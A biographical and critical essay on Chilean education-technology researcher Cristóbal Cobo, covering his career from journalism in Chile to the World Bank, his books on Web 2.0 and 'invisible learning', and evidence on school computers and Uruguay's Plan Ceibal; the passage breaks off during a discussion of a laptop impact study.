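# Cristóbal Cobo: his career and books, from communication research in Chile to education technology at the World Bank

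## Who is Cristóbal Cobo, and how did a journalist come to study educational technology?

Cristóbal Cobo (born 1976) is a Chilean communication scholar who studies how schools and school systems use digital technology. He took a journalism degree in Santiago in 1999 and worked in communications there and for the Chilean housing ministry until 2001. He then earned a master's degree (2003) and a doctorate (2005) in Barcelona. From 2005 to 2010 he worked in Mexico City at FLACSO México, the Mexican campus of the Latin American Faculty of Social Sciences, a postgraduate institution. He went to the University of Oxford on a visiting fellowship in 2009 and stayed on at the Oxford Internet Institute, the university's department for studying the internet and society. In 2014 he became founding director of the Center for Research at Fundación Ceibal in Uruguay. The foundation is linked to Plan Ceibal,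 the national programme that gives public-school students a computer and connects their schools to the internet. He joined the World Bank in 2019 and is a Senior Education Specialist there, according to his World Bank staff profile, *Cristóbal Cobo*.

Cobo's current subject is education technology, or edtech, which covers the devices, software and connectivity used for teaching, learning or running schools. His doctoral thesis was about usability, or how easily people can find information and complete tasks with an interactive system. In Mexico he began to write about Web 2.0, the mid-2000s name for websites whose users make and share the content, such as blogs, wikis and social networks. He turned to schools gradually, mostly through jobs he took.

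The fullest account of Cobo's years before Oxford is his own *Currículum Vitae*, which lists his degrees, jobs, talks and publications over twelve pages. Its latest entry is a lecture of 4 February 2009. The account is self-reported, but he wrote it while he still held the FLACSO job, and it is far more exact about titles and dates than the short biographies that came later.

### Chile: one newspaper and two housing programmes

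Cobo studied at Universidad Diego Portales, a private university in Santiago, from 1995 to 1999, and earned the professional title of journalist and a first degree in communication sciences.

Cobo's record includes little conventional journalism. He lists only one newspaper job, in 1999, at *La Segunda*, a Santiago daily of the El Mercurio company. In 1996, while still a student, he ran communications for a campaign called Campaña por la Vida Buena. He did the same from 1997 to 2000 for Un Techo para Chile, a programme that built homes for people in extreme poverty. In 2000 he moved to the housing ministry, where he was deputy director of Chile Barrio, the government's programme for informal settlements, in one southern region. He was also director of communication and social studies.

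His undergraduate thesis is closer to this work than to journalism. Its title translates as "University, communicative action and civil society: a model of communication for development". "Communicative action" is the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's term for talk in which people try to reach an understanding rather than get their own way. "Communication for development" is the branch of communication studies concerned with how information and dialogue can improve poor people's lives. The title mentions neither technology nor schooling below university level. But Cobo was already interested in what communication can do for a public service, and that interest outlasted the housing work.

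### Barcelona and the usability thesis

Cobo came to computers through work on local government. For his master's degree at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (2001–2003), he wrote a thesis on how Barcelona's city council managed its communications with citizens through "multichannel" centres, which deal with the public by several routes. In 2001 and 2002 he also worked with a communication-analysis laboratory at the university on a study for the council of Vilanova i la Geltrú, a town down the coast. The study looked at how interactive platforms functioned, and the work consisted of advice and benchmarking (comparison with what others were doing).

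Two articles he published in 2003 gave this some theoretical basis. One was about feedback between organisations and their users. The other, published by his old university in Santiago, was about the step from communication to what he called "systemic interaction". The change of vocabulary matters because newspaper readers mostly receive information, while users of an online public service do something and wait for an answer. If they cannot use the screen, the service has failed them, however good its information is.

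Cobo took up that problem in his doctorate, which he completed in the same faculty in 2005. His thesis, *Organización de la información y su impacto en la usabilidad de las tecnologías interactivas* ("The organisation of information and its impact on the usability of interactive technologies"), received the top grade, cum laude. He described its aim as optimising the interaction between people and interactive technologies.

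Cobo's title presents the arrangement of a website's content as a cause and usability as its effect. Arrangement here means which items go together, under what label, and how many steps they are from the first page. The International Organization for Standardization defines usability by effectiveness (whether users reach their goal), efficiency (how much time or effort they spend) and satisfaction (what they think of the experience). All three depend on who the users are, what they want to do and where they are doing it, so nobody can call a website usable without specifying these. The textbook way to test such a claim is to arrange the same content in two or more ways, give comparable groups of people the same tasks, and compare their errors, times and ratings.

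It is not clear whether the thesis followed that pattern. Cobo classes it as experimental research and dates the work from 2001 to 2005, but he gives neither the design nor the result in the CV. He also labels his master's thesis "experimental", although its subtitle describes it as a case study of one city council. The word may mean only that he gathered his own evidence, so it is a weak reason to suppose that he ran a controlled experiment.

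Cobo's doctorate was in communication sciences, although his World Bank biography lists a Ph.D. in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for that use. His own CV lists communication sciences, as do the Inter-American Dialogue's *Cristóbal Cobo*, a profile from the Washington policy institute where he was once a non-resident fellow, and Red Encuentros' *Cristóbal Cobo*, a speaker's biography. Their agreement proves little, since all of these texts may well be based on information from Cobo himself. The name of the faculty where he took the degree, the Facultat de Ciències de la Comunicació, is better evidence. Human-computer interaction fairly describes his thesis topic, and he used the English phrase as the title of a paper for an online congress in 2004, while he was still working on the thesis.

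Spain played a smaller part in Cobo's career than his two degrees there may suggest. The Vilanova study is the only Spanish entry among his jobs up to early 2009, and he lists no teaching or research post at a Spanish university. His first university teaching was in Mexico, and he was there before he finished his doctorate.

### Mexico: from teaching with technology to studying it

In 2004 Cobo spent twelve months as a visiting professor at the University of Colima, on Mexico's Pacific side, where he taught journalism students one course on globalisation and another on news agencies. The classes met in person, with supporting material on the web. That year he also tutored a communication course for the Institute of University Management and Leadership, entirely through a distance-learning platform. His CV mentions no earlier use of online tools in his teaching. He seems to have first used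 educational technology to teach courses, and only later to have researched it.

Through Colima, he also came into contact with FLACSO México, his next employer. He contributed to a study of information technology and economic opportunity under a Mexican national science council project directed by Ligia Tavera. He worked with FLACSO México on his part of the study, which concerned a digital animation centre in Guadalajara. By 2005 he was on FLACSO México's staff.

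Most accounts of these years also mention two other universities, but Cobo taught only a one-term course at each while working full-time elsewhere. At the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), he taught an undergraduate introduction to communication theory, which he dates from February to June 2005 but lists under 2006. At the Cuernavaca campus of Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private university, he taught a course on information technology and society from October to December 2005.

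That job was to run FLACSO México's communications and new technologies and to edit its distance-education platform. Cobo lists among his main projects the institution's website and the "architecture" of the platform, which ran on Moodle. Moodle is free, open-source software that puts a course's readings, discussion forums, assignments and marks in one place online. An institution that adopts it gets a ready-made program but has to decide how to lay out its courses so that a student in another country can find the week's reading without help. Cobo had just finished a thesis on how the arrangement of information affects its users, so this was close to applied work on the same question. In 2007 he also coordinated the technology for the platform of FLACSO's statistics and methods unit.

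He taught on these systems as well as organising them. He tutored in a FLACSO distance programme on the knowledge society, and in 2007 and 2008 he coordinated a part-online course that FLACSO ran with the University of Minnesota.

His conference papers show how quickly the subject changed. In 2005 he spoke to the annual meeting of the Mexican Association of Communication Researchers on the organisation of information and usability on the web, the topic of his thesis. A year later he presented a paper there on Web 2.0 as "a new architecture of participation". Also in 2006, he gave a keynote at a meeting on secondary schools about new internet developments and human-machine interaction studies in distance education, which connected his earlier work on usability to education. His article "Learning 2.0" came out the same year, and *Planeta Web 2.0*, his book with Hugo Pardo Kuklinski, followed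 in 2007.

The step from usability research to education was understandably easy. Usability researchers study whether people can use a system that somebody has built. With Web 2.0, the users were building the content themselves, and a teacher who took this seriously had to ask what role students should have if they could publish as readily as the school could. By 2007 Cobo was writing about an "open model" of learning and about "open source" knowledge, borrowing the term for software whose code anyone may inspect and change. In early 2009, five years before he took up the post in Uruguay, he had a chapter on open-source learning in press in Montevideo, in a volume about Plan Ceibal.

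### Coordinator, director or professor?

The biographies also disagree about his title at FLACSO. Cobo's CV lists him as coordinator of communication and new technologies for 2005–2008, and its heading, from early 2009, still gives his title as coordinator. The World Bank's biography lists him as professor and director of communications from 2005 to 2010. The Inter-American Dialogue's biography gives his title as "professor and director of Communication and New Technologies".

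The last of these is nearly the same as the CV's phrase, with "director" in place of "coordinator", so the two titles seem to refer to the same job. He may have been promoted between early 2009 and his departure in 2010, but "director" would then fit only the end of his time there, and the World Bank applies it to all five years. "Coordinator" is the safer word for the period the CV covers.

The title "professor" is harder to dismiss, although Cobo's CV does not claim it at FLACSO. He did much of what professors do. He supervised a master's thesis there on the ease of use and public value of local government websites, was a reader for another on technology in primary teaching, and sat on the editorial committee for the institution's working papers. He also belonged to the Sistema Nacional de Investigadores, Mexico's national scheme for recognising active researchers. In Spanish, *profesor*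 covers anyone who teaches at a university, so a reader who takes the English word to mean a senior chair will misunderstand his position.

### Enciclomedia

Cobo's largest assignment in education policy during these years was the evaluation of Enciclomedia, in 2007 and 2008. Enciclomedia was the Mexican government's programme to put digital technology into fifth- and sixth-grade classrooms in public primary schools. It digitised the free textbooks that the education ministry gives every pupil and linked their pages to pictures, video, sound and exercises. Teachers showed these to the class using a computer, a projector and an electronic whiteboard. Its promoters promised that it would greatly improve the quality of learning, and it became one of the most disputed education policies of its decade.

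Cobo describes himself as the external evaluator in charge of the exercise, for the ministry's department of basic education and in connection with CONEVAL, the federal council that oversees the evaluation of social programmes. He says he used the logical framework matrix but does not give the findings.

The matrix is a table in which a programme's planners must spell out their reasoning. From bottom to top, its rows cover activities, the goods or services these should produce, the programme's immediate purpose, and the wider goal. For each row, the planners fill in columns with a plain statement, an indicator, a source for the figures, and the assumptions that must hold if one level is to lead to the next. In a case like Enciclomedia, the levels would run roughly from installing equipment and training teachers, through classrooms where the equipment works and teachers use it, to pupils who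 learn more.

This method is useful for identifying a programme that tracks the number of whiteboards but no higher-level results. Finding out whether children learned more requires a comparison with similar classes outside the programme, so the method is poorly suited to that question. Even a favourable evaluation would therefore have been better evidence of Enciclomedia's good design and management than of its effect on pupils.

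In February 2007 Cobo gave a video lecture on educational technology in Latin America to an audience at the University of Minnesota. In its subtitle he placed the changes "in the infrastructure and not in the teaching methods". The CV dates the evaluation only by year, so the lecture may have come before it or at its start. Either way, the lecture is evidence of what he thought going in, not a finding of the evaluation. That October he spoke in person at Minnesota, this time on Enciclomedia.

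In June 2008 Cobo did research for the Chilean office of Burson-Marsteller, a public relations firm, to support a Chilean education ministry project to improve technology services for teaching. From September to December he led a FLACSO study, requested by the national association of universities, that compared distance education in Mexico with practice abroad. The World Bank credits him with consulting for national education programmes in Mexico, Chile, Ecuador, Peru and Argentina. The jobs in his CV clearly support this for Mexico, but only indirectly for Chile, through his work for the public relations firm. The CV lists a course he coordinated and some lectures for Ecuador, only lectures for Argentina, and nothing for Peru, so any government consulting in those three countries probably came in later years.

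By the start of 2009, Cobo was describing himself as both a coordinator at FLACSO and a visiting fellow at an Oxford research centre on skills, attached to the university's education department.

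## What did he write with Hugo Pardo Kuklinski and John Moravec?

Cobo published his first book in 2007, while working at FLACSO México. He wrote it with Hugo Pardo Kuklinski, a friend who had done his doctorate alongside him at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona and had since joined a research group on digital interaction at the Universitat de Vic, in Catalonia. Pardo Kuklinski also edited a series for the University of Barcelona, which opened with his own *Geekonomía* (2010). He proposed the second title in the series, which Cobo wrote with John Moravec.

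Moravec is an American education researcher who was in the University of Minnesota's department of organisational leadership, policy and development when he and Cobo wrote together. He later edited *Knowmad Society* (2013), a collection on the future of work and learning. In *Aprendizaje Invisible*, Cobo and Moravec (2011) trace their book partly to experimental training programmes run through Minnesota and FLACSO México in countries including Ecuador, Chile and Peru. Their partnership probably began around the part-online course that Cobo coordinated with Minnesota in 2007 and 2008. The course fits their description of the programmes, although they give no dates and do not name it.

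### Planeta Web 2.0

Cobo Romaní and Pardo Kuklinski (2007) put the central question of *Planeta Web 2.0* in its subtitle, which translates as "Collective intelligence or fast-food media". (Romaní is Cobo's second surname.) Collective intelligence, a phrase they take from the philosopher Pierre Lévy, is what many people can work out by pooling their knowledge, as they do on Wikipedia. Fast-food media are quick to consume, amateurish and soon replaced. Both descriptions fitted the web of 2007, when YouTube, Flickr and Facebook were growing alongside hundreds of lesser sites trying to attract users.

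The authors define Web 2.0 using seven principles from Tim O'Reilly, the American publisher who did most to spread the term. In his account, programs run on the web rather than on one person's machine. They draw on the collective intelligence of their users, and companies compete on how well they manage the resulting database. Makers can change the software at any time, so they no longer release numbered editions. The programming is light and simple, the software works on more than one kind of device, and it gives users a richer experience than a page of text.

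These principles describe a type of software and cannot answer the question in the subtitle, because a site could satisfy all seven and still contain little worth reading.

The two authors divided the chapters roughly along the lines of their question. Cobo wrote about collective creation, the range of applications and education, while Pardo Kuklinski wrote the introductory chapter and the chapters on mobile devices and criticism of Web 2.0. Cobo starts from "intercreativity", a word that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, used for people making things together rather than just reading what others had made. On this account, Web 2.0 was less new than its promoters suggested, because its main elements already existed in the 1990s.

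In his chapter on applications, Cobo returned to the subject of his thesis, but on the new sites users organised the information themselves, attaching their own labels, or tags, to photographs and links instead of following a librarian's hierarchy. Cobo still tried to classify the applications, which the introduction describes as academic "hara-kiri" because the list would never stop changing. Alejandro Piscitelli, who wrote the prologue and was then running the Argentine education portal educ.ar, counted 610 entries in the main inventory and another 112 in the education chapter.

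Piscitelli praised the book but objected to exaggerated language about its subject. By his figures, only 5% to 10% of people on the web used these tools, and he thought it wrong to rank applications with a few thousand users alongside YouTube or MySpace. The book's introduction says the term is overused but worth keeping, because outsiders can understand it and the alternatives fit badly. "Social networks", for instance, would also cover a company's private intranet.

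Pardo Kuklinski's objections concern the web itself. Popular sites had no real business model, copyright violations went unresolved, and many people lacked the skills to take part. He also discusses preferential attachment, the tendency of pages with many links to attract more. Somebody who starts a blog about volcanoes will probably link to a page that other bloggers already recommend, which makes that page easier to find and the next blogger more likely to choose it. Nearly all readers can end up at a few sites even when everyone is free to publish. This weakens the hopeful view more than complaints about amateur writing do, because it can happen without anyone behaving badly.

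In their introduction, Cobo Romaní and Pardo Kuklinski say they think collective creation could help build a fairer and more efficient society, but they warn readers against going along with grand claims about it. On this view, the tools make collective intelligence possible, and "fast-food media" fairly describes much of what people were doing with them.

They are more hopeful about education. Cobo wanted schools and universities to use networked computers for finding, judging, combining and creating information, with students building knowledge together. He wrote about what the tools made possible, but a teacher would still need to know whether a class that writes a wiki learns more than one that writes essays.

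The authors published the book free online and printed only 100 copies, for universities, libraries and research centres. They labelled it "version 0.1", like unfinished software, although its licence did not allow anyone to modify it. Pardo Kuklinski later claimed that it had been downloaded more than 200,000 times from the official site by April 2011. He also dated the book to early 2007, but its title pages are dated September.

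### From a blog post to *Aprendizaje invisible*

The phrase "invisible learning" slightly predates the printed date of *Planeta Web 2.0*. Cobo used it in a May 2007 blog post about mobile devices. *Aprendizaje invisible, ¿una nueva forma de aprender?* (Guajardo Santos, 2015) also gives this origin. Cobo thought online courses had mostly combined new technology with an old model of teaching, in which information passes from teacher to student. He saw pocket devices as a second chance, and hoped for learning that went on continuously and informally, through everyday contact with other people.

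The book followed in April 2011, with a first printing of 1,000 copies. The publisher charged at least five euros for the electronic edition and planned to make it free after recovering its costs. This time the licence allowed readers to adapt the text. William Dutton wrote the foreword. He was director of the Oxford Internet Institute, where Cobo was by then a research fellow.

Cobo and Moravec decline to define invisible learning in a sentence. Their examples mostly concern learning that happens outside formal teaching and that schools seldom recognise or assess. They draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which a person has but cannot fully put into words, and add that teachers likewise teach more than they can evaluate. They also use "invisible learning" to name a proposal to rebuild education so that it takes such learning seriously. One can accept that people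 learn a great deal outside school and still reject the proposal.

The definition of invisible learning is also inconsistent. One diagram includes formal, non-formal, informal and accidental learning in it. Elsewhere, a table contrasts it with formal learning, presenting formal learning as expensive and producing little that is meaningful, and invisible learning as cheap and meaningful.

In their introduction, the authors set out five principles that use "invisible" in different senses. Unusual talents, skills learned in informal places such as the home, and digital skills such as searching well are invisible because schools fail to recognise them. Technology becomes invisible when people take it for granted, like the American teenager who asked the writer Don Tapscott how fascinating adults find a refrigerator. The authors also want to make certain practices invisible by getting rid of them,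 including heavy memorisation and exams without internet access.

Their example for the first principle is Lim Ding Wen, a boy from Singapore. At nine he wrote Doodle Kids, an iPhone program that let people draw and then erase the picture by shaking the phone. It had nearly a million downloads by the time of the book, and he knew at least half a dozen programming languages. On a standard school test, every child answers the same questions on the syllabus and is penalised for wrong answers, so Lim's ability would hardly show. He had also learned to program by trying something, seeing it fail and trying again, while children learn from exams to avoid mistakes.

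The authors admit that he was exceptional. They do not say how he did at school or whether his teachers knew about the program, so his case shows that a test can miss a talent, but not that his school missed it. The same problem applies to Paul McCartney, whom they cite, following the education writer Ken Robinson, as someone whose talent developed after he left school. Such books leave out people whose talents never developed, and one would have to count those people before deciding how much harm schools do.

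They describe Peer-to-Peer University as a possible remedy. This online project offered free courses of up to ten weeks in which small groups taught one another. The Mozilla Foundation, which makes the Firefox browser, certified the web programming courses, and students built portfolios of work to show employers. This is a much more usable example than a child prodigy because it includes a way to check what people have learned. The authors accept that it would not suit every profession.

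### Knowmads and Society 3.0

Moravec wrote the first main chapter, which divides modern history into three stages. Society 1.0 was agricultural and then industrial. Most people had fixed jobs in clear hierarchies, and governments built schools to supply obedient workers and officials. Society 2.0 is the knowledge society, in which people interpret information and share it through networks. Society 3.0 is the near future, driven by accelerating technology, globalisation and a new kind of worker.

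Moravec had coined the word "knowmad", from "know" and "nomad", in 2008 for a creative person who can work with almost anyone, anywhere and at any time. Knowmads are valuable for their personal knowledge, which they carry from one setting to another. He gives the example of an investment banker who sits down beside an architect in a café and starts a conversation that might lead to a new product. The chapter includes a "passport" of nineteen traits, among them digital literacy, quick unlearning and no fear of failure.

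Moravec concludes that schools should care about how people learn, not what they learn, because if technology keeps accelerating, nobody can predict the jobs that today's children will do, and teaching them facts in case they prove useful is wasteful. But the same uncertainty applies to skills. If we can't imagine the future, it is hard to see how anyone could list nineteen traits that will be valuable in it. Cobo is more careful in a later chapter, where he insists that what people learn still matters.

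The two also seem to differ about how much of the existing education system to replace. Moravec says that educational reform is not worth fighting for and that it is time to start again. Cobo writes that invisible learning does not call for the end of formal education, and in their joint summary the two write that reinventing learning does not mean starting from zero. They never fully reconcile these positions. A ministry could act on Cobo's version, but Moravec is mainly inviting people to open new schools.

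### What Cobo made of the evidence on school computers

Cobo's chapter on technology has the most evidence. He begins with two predictions. In 1984 Seymour Papert, the MIT pioneer of computers in education, wrote that there would be no schools in the future, and a 2008 study for the European Commission's research centre described a 2020 in which the old classrooms were a historical relic. Cobo doubted both predictions, and schools still existed after 2020.

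He then reviews reports by the European Commission, the OECD and others on the effects of computers in schools. Almost all European schools were online by the mid-2000s, but the Commission found the effect on education smaller than it had hoped. The OECD found no conclusive proof that technology improved academic performance. Cobo thought the Nordic countries had done better by training teachers, giving local government a greater leading role and changing other parts of the system at the same time, though he warned against exporting their model.

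One OECD finding did help his argument. In the 2006 round of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, scores varied more with how often pupils used a computer at home than with how often they used one at school. Cobo took this as a sign that the interesting learning was happening outside school. But families with more money and education are more likely to have a computer and to help children use it. The OECD itself said that pupils' ability to benefit from computers was closely linked to their economic, cultural and social resources.

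In a survey of more than 5,600 pupils in Uruguay's school laptop programme, 45% had learned to use the laptop from their peers, 36% by themselves and only 19% with a teacher's help. Cobo and Moravec cite this in favour of informal learning. But 53% of the better-off pupils had learned from a friend or relative, compared with 14% of the poorest, who relied more on school and on teaching themselves. A policy that relied on learning outside school could therefore leave the poorest children with the least help. Moravec asks what happens to the other 99% if only 1% benefit from invisible learning. He answers that they have the same right to it, but his plan for reaching them is little more than to work gradually and set an example.

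In the next chapter Cobo surveys movements with similar aims. One was lifelong learning, which was already official European policy. Another was "edupunk", a 2008 term for the idea that teachers should build their own online spaces and stop buying commercial packages. Cobo accepts that some work requires a diploma, and remarks that nobody would want an operation from a self-taught surgeon. But he argues that many other abilities need no diploma, and that employers and schools should find ways to recognise them.

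Moravec then describes ways of thinking about the future that readers can try. One is the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. The last chapter collects ten key ideas, interviews and contributions from an open call.

### Can anyone test a "protoparadigm"?

Cobo and Moravec call invisible learning a "metatheory" rather than a theory, meaning a frame for combining other people's ideas about learning without putting any one of them first. They also call it a "protoparadigm", a paradigm still under construction, and say it is in beta, the software industry's word for a version that users try before it is finished. They compare the book to a kernel, the core of an operating system, on which others can build.

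Nobody can test this kind of frame as a whole, because it makes no specific predictions and is compatible with any finding about formal or informal learning. That is not a serious fault, since a way of looking at education can be useful without being true or false. But it becomes one when the authors use the frame to explain away evidence. Cobo asks whether technology in schools has no effect or whether traditional tests cannot measure it. This is a fair question, but if every disappointing result counts as a sign of invisible benefits, no result could show that an education technology programme had failed.

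Researchers can test for a hidden benefit by naming it in advance, say better problem-solving, and then measuring it in classes with and without the technology. Cobo goes some way towards this by asking for new kinds of assessment and pointing to PIAAC, the OECD's programme for testing adults, which was to include solving problems with digital tools.

Parts of the argument can be tested now, and the book gives some evidence for them. A Canadian study by the sociologist David Livingstone found that most adults spent an average of about 15 hours a week on informal learning. Jay Cross, a writer on workplace training, estimated that about 80% of learning at work is informal. These figures support the claim that informal learning is common, though hours spent are a poor guide to how much people learned. Spanish research from 2010 found that overqualified workers earned more from their education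 if they had also taken courses outside the formal system. The courses may have taught them something useful, but it may also be that more ambitious workers take more courses.

The authors list training programmes and action research in several countries as part of their preparation for the book, but give no measured results. Other researchers have since used the concept in field studies, for example to study technology-based training for unemployed adults through interviews, ethnography, diaries and a questionnaire. Such studies can show what people learned outside the syllabus, but not whether courses designed around invisible learning get better results.

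A few years after the book, Moravec wrote a three-part series on "a new theory for invisible learning" for Education Futures, his consultancy and blog. He says that he and Cobo "initially" structured the idea as a metatheory, and he restates its core as the quantitative claim that most of what we learn comes through informal, non-formal and chance experiences. That claim could be debated with figures, but there is no agreed unit of learning.

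### Objections and reception

Before publication, some people complained to Cobo and Moravec that education already had enough labels. They reply that labels are soon forgotten and that the substance either remains or changes into something else. They also grant that they lost depth by covering every level of schooling across several continents. They claim little novelty. Guajardo Santos asks in the title of an article whether this is a new way of learning, and Cobo and Moravec's answer is that Ivan Illich, Paulo Freire and others had made much of the case decades earlier. Cobo quotes a 1926 book on adult education to the same effect.

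Juan Freire of the University of A Coruña, one of the experts they interviewed, raised a harder objection. He said that when universities spot an innovative practice, they certify it and so "freeze" it. Cobo wants institutions to recognise what people learn informally. If Freire is right, recognition may turn that learning into another course with a syllabus and an exam. Peer-to-Peer University's portfolios are a partial answer, because an employer can look at finished work without dictating how someone learned to do it.

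Forés Miravalles (2012) wrote an early two-page notice of the book, *Reseña de* ("Review of"), in a journal of the University of Barcelona, which was her own university and the book's publisher. In Mexico, the journal *Reencuentro* reprinted part of the opening chapter as Cobo and Moravec's *Introducción al aprendizaje invisible*.

Ten years after publication, Moravec wrote on the Education Futures blog that neither author had expected such a reception, particularly in Latin America and Spain. He reported that teacher-training universities had adopted the book and that it had inspired new schools. He was surprised that people still used it, and wondered whether this was "perhaps an indictment" of education systems that adapt slowly. His other explanation was that people could still build a better future for education. He did not address specific criticisms or say how pupils at the new schools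 had done.

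## What did he do at Oxford and in Uruguay?

Cobo went to Oxford in 2009 to study how schools could give young people the digital skills they would need at work. He was a visiting fellow at SKOPE, the Centre on Skills, Knowledge and Organisational Performance, which Oxford ran with Cardiff University. The British Economic and Social Research Council and the American Social Science Research Council supported his fellowship. Digital skills were topical because the European Union had made digital competence one of eight key competencies in the Lisbon Agenda, its plan for growth and jobs.

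### A review of sixteen studies

Cobo did the work for *Strategies to Promote the Development of E-competencies in the Next Generation* (Cobo Romani, 2009) between March and May 2009, and SKOPE published it that November. He compared sixteen studies from 2001 to 2009. Four were worldwide, six European and four North American, with one each from Israel and Colombia. He asked whether pupils learned more in schools with more computers, whether teachers in those schools used computers more, and whether pupils who used computers more learned more. He found no consistent relationship for any of the three.

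The studies often had conflicting results. A handbook for the World Bank reported that two large American studies had linked school computers to higher test scores, while an Australian study had found no link. It also cited two large studies in which children with computers at home did worse, but the OECD found that home use was associated with better performance.

The Colombian study was a randomised experiment, so it is better evidence than a comparison between schools that chose to buy computers and schools that did not. Teachers received computers, training and technical help, but still did not use the computers in their lessons. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when teachers do use them. It shows that a ministry cannot count on teachers to use what it buys, even after training them.

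One of Cobo's criteria for choosing studies was that they explore problems, causes of failure or possible solutions, so he was likely to find many failures. The sixteen studies he chose are good evidence that buying computers often does not raise achievement, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. He also wrote that the lack of a clear correlation did not prove that pupils had learned little or nothing from technology.

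He proposed that schools aim for "e-competencies", which he divided into e-awareness and four literacies: technological, informational, digital and media. A questionnaire with fixed answers cannot test these well, since a pupil who can use a word processor may be unable to judge what she finds online. He suggested portfolios and simulations as alternatives. He also wanted governments to ask teachers and pupils what technology they needed, because most schools received what somebody else had bought.

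Cobo rejected the popular idea that children are "digital natives" who understand computers because they grew up with them. He cited research that found no good evidence that young people were expert searchers, although they were very confident of their ability. This fits badly with his admiration for the Nordic countries, where many people had taught themselves. In one Norwegian survey, 69% of users had learned by trial and error, but that figure doesn't show how well they learned. If young people overrate their skills, self-teaching may be part of the problem.

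### When was he at the Oxford Internet Institute?

The Inter-American Dialogue lists Cobo as an associated researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) from 2009 to 2019, but the 2009 start is doubtful. His fellowship that year was at SKOPE, a different part of the university, and the monograph he published there in November still gave FLACSO México as his institution. His biography on the OII's *Transmedia Literacy* project page also places him at SKOPE in 2009 and at FLACSO until 2010. It gives no dates for his OII posts, but he seems to have become a full-time research fellow there in 2010.

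The end date of Cobo's time at Oxford depends on whether one counts his years as an associate researcher. *Dr. Cristóbal Cobo*, a speaker's biography from WISE, an education organisation in Qatar, lists him as both a director at Fundación Ceibal and an associate researcher at the OII, and he still gave both affiliations in 2018. "Ten years at Oxford" therefore means roughly a year that began at SKOPE, four years at the OII, and five more as an associate while his main job was in Uruguay.

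At the OII he mostly worked on European projects with many partners. One was about innovation networks along Europe's Atlantic coast, another was about the social and economic effects of the internet, and a third was an attempt to build an interdisciplinary "internet science".

### OportUnidad and the case for open access

The project closest to Cobo's earlier work was OportUnidad, which promoted open educational resources (OER) in Latin American universities. OER are teaching materials that anyone may use, adapt and share without charge. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OportUnidad*, the project ran from January 2012 to June 2014 with money from the European Commission. Edul@b (2011), a research group at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, the project's Spanish partner, counted twelve universities, each in a different country.

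The Università degli Studi Guglielmo Marconi in Italy was the overall coordinator of OportUnidad, according to the OII's announcement *Latin American Higher Education Organisations Invited to Join EC-Funded Open Education Practices* (2012). The OII's biography of Cobo credits him with coordinating the project, but he was probably in charge of the research, or of Oxford's share of it.

The partners planned to study successful examples around the world, find out what Latin American universities were already doing, and then write a common "agenda", a set of guidelines on teaching methods, technology, organisation and ways of paying for open materials. They would then train staff at fifty to sixty more institutions for free and help each one adapt the agenda to its own circumstances. They called the approach "bottom-up", meaning that each university would decide what to share and how. Cobo had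 used the same term at SKOPE for consulting teachers and pupils.

Cobo, Stefanelli and colleagues presented the *OportUnidad* project at a conference on open education in April 2012. The partners also published a compendium of case studies and interviews from both continents. The compendium can't establish whether lecturers kept sharing and reusing materials after the European funding ended, which would be the real test of the project.

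In a 2015 interview for a London School of Economics blog, Cobo argued more broadly that science excludes many communities that might be just as interested in producing or reading it, because they don't know English or can't access academic journal databases. Open access removes only the financial barrier. An English-language journal without a paywall is still useless to a teacher in rural Peru who reads only Spanish, while a researcher who publishes free of charge in Spanish will lose many readers abroad. Cobo called this a trade-off.

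That year he also published a paper with Monica Bulger and Jonathan Bright on why some students in MOOCs, online courses open to very large numbers of people, arrange to meet in person. The three researchers compared developing with industrialised countries. The subject fit with Cobo's years of writing about what people learn from one another.

### Plan Ceibal

Plan Ceibal began in 2007 as a national version of One Laptop per Child, a campaign by Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Uruguayan government started in the provinces and reached Montevideo, the capital, last. By October 2009 every pupil and teacher in the public primary schools had a laptop, and by 2013 the programme also covered secondary schools. Pupils could take the laptops home and connect to free Wi-Fi at school or in public squares. *Plan Ceibal en Uruguay*, a 2018 book chapter by Rivera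 Vargas and Cobo Romaní, puts the average cost at US$56.2 million a year, or nearly 5% of Uruguay's budget for public primary and secondary schools.

Plan Ceibal's clearest success was in access to computers. In 2006 only 5.7% of people in the poorest fifth of the population had a computer at home, compared with almost 49% in the richest fifth. By 2010 the figures were 57.9% and 65%, so the gap had fallen from about 43 percentage points to 7 in four years. Computers were getting cheaper everywhere, which might have narrowed the gap somewhat anyway, but it is hard to see how it could have shrunk that much without the government's laptops.

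Plan Ceibal reported directly to the president and was separate from the national education authority, which made delivery faster but cooperation with teachers harder. Some teachers' assemblies complained that the government had put laptops ahead of other needs and given educators little say. In 2009 Cobo had warned against buying technology this way, but the laptops had been in classrooms for years by the time he arrived in Uruguay.

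### The research centre

Fundación Ceibal was meant to produce and fund independent research to inform decisions about education. Rivera Vargas and Cobo date its creation to 2015, but according to Cobo's biographies, he started as founding director of its Center for Research in 2014. He may have begun work before the foundation formally existed.

The foundation's research priorities included the social uses of technology, digital teaching materials, teacher training, and new ways of teaching and assessing. One priority, "extended" learning achievements, covered informal learning and new ways of measuring results. Cobo and Moravec had called for something similar in *Aprendizaje invisible*, and Cobo now had an institution that could fund research on it. With ANII, Uruguay's national research agency, the foundation opened a fund to researchers in Uruguay and abroad, and by 2018 it had supported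 28 projects.

Cobo also worked on learning analytics, the study of data from pupils' use of educational software. Until 2015, Plan Ceibal had used such data mainly to run its services. In 2017 Cobo and three colleagues, Aguerrebere, Gómez and Mateu, wrote about combining this data into a many-sided profile of each user. Researchers could use the profiles to find patterns in how pupils work online, predict their behaviour and estimate how engaged they are.

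A school could use the profiles to notice that a pupil is losing interest before she drops out. But because the programme reached nearly every child in public education, they could also become an unusually complete record of a generation's schooling. It is also much harder for a family to avoid the public school system than to decline a commercial app.

### Did the laptops raise test scores?

The best-known evaluation of Plan Ceibal's effect on learning covers its first two years, well before Cobo's arrival. *El impacto en el aprendizaje del programa Una Laptop por Niño* (De Melo, Machado and Miranda, 2017) followed about 2,080 pupils in 90 public schools. The children took mathematics and reading tests in October 2006, when they were in third grade and none had a laptop, and again in October 2009, when most were in sixth grade and all had one. Some had received their laptops almost two years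 before the second tests, and others less than a month before.

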